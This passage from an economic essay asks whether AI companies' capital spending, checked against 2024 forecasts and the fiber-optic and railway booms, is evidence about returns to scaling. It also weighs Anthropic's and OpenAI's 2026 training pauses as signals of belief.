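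Apple could have afforded to join the boom, but it spent only about $13 billion on capex in its 2025 financial year. Its restraint is informative because nearly everyone else is building. But Apple mostly sells devices and can rent AI from others, so it may have no strong view on scaling.

### Spending after DeepSeek R1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

If companies adjusted their spending to evidence about scaling, outsiders could learn from the changes. Three releases in 2025 seemed to weaken the case for buying chips. Alphabet and Meta publish annual spending guidance, and the table shows their guidance after each release, in billions of dollars.

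| When guidance appeared | Release since the previous guidance | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 75 | 60–65 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 75 | 64–72 |
| July 2025 | – | 85 | 66–72 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 91–93 | 70–72 |
| January–February 2026, for 2026 | – | 175–185 | 115–135 |

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It performed about as well as American rivals at a fraction of the price, and Nvidia lost $600 billion of market value in a day, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). Investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips. DeepSeek said it had spent about $6 million on development, but this covered only the final training run of the underlying model.

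However, DeepSeek's R1 was evidence of better efficiency, which is compatible with undiminished returns to compute. It was also a success for reinforcement learning. Sundar Pichai said that cheaper methods would add to demand, and Satya Nadella made the same argument in The Irish Times' *Microsoft, Meta defend hefty AI spending after DeepSeek stuns tech world* (2025). Amazon announced about $105 billion of capex for the year, while analysts had expected $86 billion (Shibu, 2025, *Amazon Intends to Spend Over $100 Billion on AI This Year*). RCR Wireless' *AI infrastructure investment updates from Microsoft, Meta* reports that Microsoft expected its capex to stay near $22.6 billion a quarter for two more quarters.

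GPT-4.5, which followed in February, was a more direct test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* presented it as an example of scaling up pretraining. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* called it underwhelming at first sight, because it cost much more than earlier models and scored worse on benchmarks than some models that were months old. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* argued that RL works better on models with more pretraining. OpenAI's own measurements were better than the public reaction suggested, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss and a higher capability score than GPT-4o. Alphabet kept its spending guidance unchanged in April and raised it in July. Meta (2025) raised its guidance in April, partly to build more data centers for AI.

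In August 2025 OpenAI called GPT-5 a "significant leap in intelligence" (*Introducing GPT-5*, 2025), but many observers saw an incremental improvement. GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling, because its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. From July to September, the quarter GPT-5 came out, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $78 billion, up 89% on a year earlier. In October all three raised their spending forecasts (Bloomberg, 2025, *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge*). By February 2026 Alphabet planned to spend up to $185 billion that year and Amazon $200 billion (Angelo, 2026, *Big Tech's $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden's economy, unsettling investors*).

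None of the three releases led to a visible cut. Either the companies knew the bad news was misleading, or they would have built anyway. If a company would raise its guidance 90% of the time after good news about scaling and 85% of the time after bad news, an observer who thought good and bad news equally likely should, after seeing it raise guidance, put the chance of good news at only about 51%. Two quarters is also a short test, because much of the spending reflects earlier orders, and GPT-4.5 came out before companies had finished responding to R1.

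Customer demand is a simpler explanation for the spending. When Alphabet raised its capital spending guidance in July 2025, Pichai attributed the increase to demand for cloud services, according to ITPro's *Alphabet to spend $10bn more this year on cloud kit* (2025). S&P Global (2025) reports that by that autumn Amazon's cloud backlog was $200 billion and Google's was $155 billion, up 82% on the year before. In July 2026 Alphabet added another $15 billion to its plans despite continued delays to its flagship AI model (Sophia and Cai, 2026, *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud-driven quarterly beat*). It had just reported its best quarter of cloud growth. Alphabet presumably knew more about the delayed model than anyone, and it still raised its planned spending. Its capital spending seems to follow customer orders more closely than research results.

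Higher spending guidance doesn't always mean more compute. Meta (2026) raised its spending range by $10 billion in April 2026 mainly because it expected components to cost more.

### What people expected in 2024

Expectations from 2024 can now be checked. In June of that year, *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast a one-gigawatt training cluster around 2026 and models that would outpace college graduates by 2025 or 2026. *The New York Times* and The Information reported OpenAI's internal financial forecasts that autumn. In October, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that "powerful AI", his term for something like the "country of geniuses", could arrive as early as 2026.

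| Expectation in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| A one-gigawatt cluster around 2026 | Amazon's New Carlisle site has reached about 1,037 megawatts |
| OpenAI revenue of $11.6 billion in 2025 | $13.07 billion |
| OpenAI losses of $44 billion in total from 2023 to 2028 | OpenAI now expects to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030 |
| Powerful AI possible as early as 2026 | In February 2026 Amodei gave even odds that it was one to three years away |

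The developers' expectations about capability have held up well. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it highlighted the model's scores on a high school mathematics competition. Two years later an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The evaluation group METR now finds that models are improving so fast at skills useful for AI research that they are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Revenue has also grown quickly. Anthropic brought in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $1 billion in all of 2024. OpenAI's forecast of its costs was far too low, but its researchers could be right about scaling even if its finance staff misjudged the cost.

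Erdil's sceptical forecast was that Nvidia's sales would grow at a pace somewhere between linear and a continued exponential. Sales had been adding about $20 billion to their annual rate each quarter. Starting from the quarter to January 2025, linear growth at that pace would have brought the annual rate to about $280 billion by mid-2026, and doubling every year would have brought it to about $440 billion. The actual rate was about $390 billion, nearer to the exponential. But most of those sales are the data center spending itself, so they aren't evidence that the spending was wise.

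Revenue per chip is a better test. Erdil noted that it had not grown since ChatGPT appeared and thought it might fall by the end of the decade. But at Anthropic, at least, revenue per dollar of compute has more than tripled since the first half of 2025. This supports the builders' belief, though the returns on chips ordered for 2029 are still unknown.

### The fiber-optic boom and Britain's railways

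In the five years after Congress opened American telecommunications to more competition in 1996, companies invested roughly $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in fiber-optic cables, switches and wireless networks. They expected enormous growth in internet traffic. UUNET, which ran one of the largest internet backbones, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, and the US Commerce Department repeated the claim in 1998. At that rate, traffic would grow 12.5-fold every year.

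Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs found that traffic had grown that fast only in 1995 and 1996, and had roughly doubled each year afterwards. Over four years, the faster rate would multiply traffic by almost 25,000, while doubling each year would multiply it by 16. Odlyzko estimated that American backbones carried about 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996 and between 80,000 and 140,000 at the end of 2002. Demand therefore grew more than 50-fold in six years but was still far too low.

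Capacity had grown much faster. Engineers had learned to send many colors of light down a single fiber, each carrying its own data. With the newest equipment of 2001, a fiber that once carried 2.5 gigabits a second on one color could carry 160 colors at ten gigabits a second each, or 640 times as much. That year, Merrill Lynch estimated that carriers were using less than 3% of installed capacity. Prices on the main routes fell by around 90%.

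Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fiber network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom, which owned UUNET and had been faking its accounts, failed in July 2002. That month, Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told Congress that the industry had lost about 500,000 jobs and $2 trillion of market value. Internet traffic kept growing throughout, and much of the fiber later carried video and cloud services for other companies.

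The builders were right that the internet would need vast capacity, but many of them still lost everything. UUNET had better data than almost anyone, yet it was the main source of the false figure, so deferring to insiders would have been a mistake. The gains from sending several colors of light through one fiber resemble the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI performance. In both cases, the same equipment does much more, so revenue grows only if demand grows faster than prices fall.

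AI companies are in a better position in 2026 than fiber companies were in 2001, since Microsoft is rationing chips rather than leaving them unused. Even so, S&P Global finds that capex relative to depreciation has already passed its dot-com peak. It expects investment booms to end when the next project earns less than it costs to finance, but it doesn't say that AI has reached that point. If AI companies overbuild, later owners will get less lasting use from what they built, because AI chips last only about six years while fiber can last for decades.

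Britain's railway boom ended similarly. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and passengers used it, but railway shares lost around two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850.

### What a crash would show

Some sceptics of near-term AGI argue that a collapse in AI investment would be strong evidence against AGI arriving soon, but that a boom is only weak evidence for it, because financial analysts justify the boom with ordinary uses such as office software and customer service. They compare investment to chess. If computers could not play chess, AGI would clearly be far off, but IBM's Deep Blue played it very well in 1996 and AGI did not soon follow. Others reply that a crash could have many causes, and that anyone who would expect AGI later after a crash should expect it sooner during a boom.

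Bayes' rule supports part of each argument. Suppose an observer puts the chance of AGI soon at 30%, and thinks a crash has a 10% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 40% chance if it isn't. The observer's estimate should fall to about 10% after a crash and rise to 39% if no crash comes. The crash moves the estimate about twice as far, but a continued boom is still some evidence that AGI is near.

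The result depends on how much more likely a crash is when AGI is far off, which depends on what caused the crash. If lenders withdrew because interest rates had risen, or if developers cut prices until nobody made money, the crash would be weak evidence about whether larger models get better. The telecommunications crash happened while traffic was still doubling every year. If several developers trained much larger models and found no improvement, that would be strong evidence against scaling, even if share prices held up.

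A crash could also delay AGI by itself, because developers would have less money for chips. In the earlier example where halving the reducible loss takes seven and a half years, freezing compute would double that time. Erdil argues that researchers need compute to find better algorithms, so the delay could be even longer. So someone could expect AGI later after a crash without changing their mind about returns to compute.

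### Slowing down as evidence of belief

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

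On the day of the announcement, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and prove they have enough safeguards before passing each limit. They said OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI had already put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold in August.

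These actions are more direct evidence about capability than a data center is. Strong sales of existing models give a company a reason to buy chips, but not to fear the next model. A plan for a record RL run also shows what OpenAI wanted the compute for, and the companies' stated reasons concern progress in AI. In June, Anthropic said that slowing AI development would probably be good, citing internal evidence that AI was helping to build its successors (Gizmodo). Pachocki wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Outlook Business).

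But a delay is cheap for a company that expects little from its next model. Suppose one company, the believer, thinks the model will add $50 billion a year to sales, and another, the doubter, thinks it will add $5 billion. The believer would expect a six-week delay to cost about $5.8 billion, and the doubter about $0.6 billion. If a reputation for powerful, carefully built AI is worth $1 billion to either company, the doubter gains from the delay and the believer loses. A signal of the kind Spence described has to cost the doubter more than the believer, and this one costs the doubter less. A believer would delay only for some other reason, such as fear of what the model might do. The delay is therefore good evidence of belief only to someone who already trusts that Anthropic cares about safety.

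On a cynical reading, Anthropic gave up very little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether it had just finished pretraining its latest models and was going to spend those weeks on post-training anyway. This is plausible, since Anthropic had a much-improved internal model in November. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic had also filed to sell shares five weeks before the announcement, and investors may like a company whose models are so strong that it has to slow down. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing,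 but says that at other times it doesn't.

OpenAI's proposal is easier to doubt. It doesn't specify a first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty, so it commits OpenAI to almost nothing. It could also be a sign of weak belief in returns to compute. Rivals that expect to lose money by building, but to lose more by holding back alone, would welcome an agreement to stop. A developer that was missing its revenue targets, as OpenAI was in June, might simply want a justification for spending less.

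OpenAI's other conduct makes that explanation less likely. It raised its compute plan to $856 billion in July, and it published its pretraining losses even though, as Pachocki acknowledged, this gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Some of its researchers had also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that one of them, Leo Gao, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Researchers don't have to raise money for data centers, and a slowdown could reduce the value of any shares they hold.

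Anthropic, too, delayed its next model without reducing its $900.9 billion of commitments. A company that expected little from that model could easily accept the delay, but keeping the commitments would be reckless unless the company was very sure of demand for its existing models. The delay would be much stronger evidence if outsiders confirmed that the training run had been ready to start in November. Independent evaluators may be able to check this, because Anthropic has begun giving them roughly the access its own employees have.
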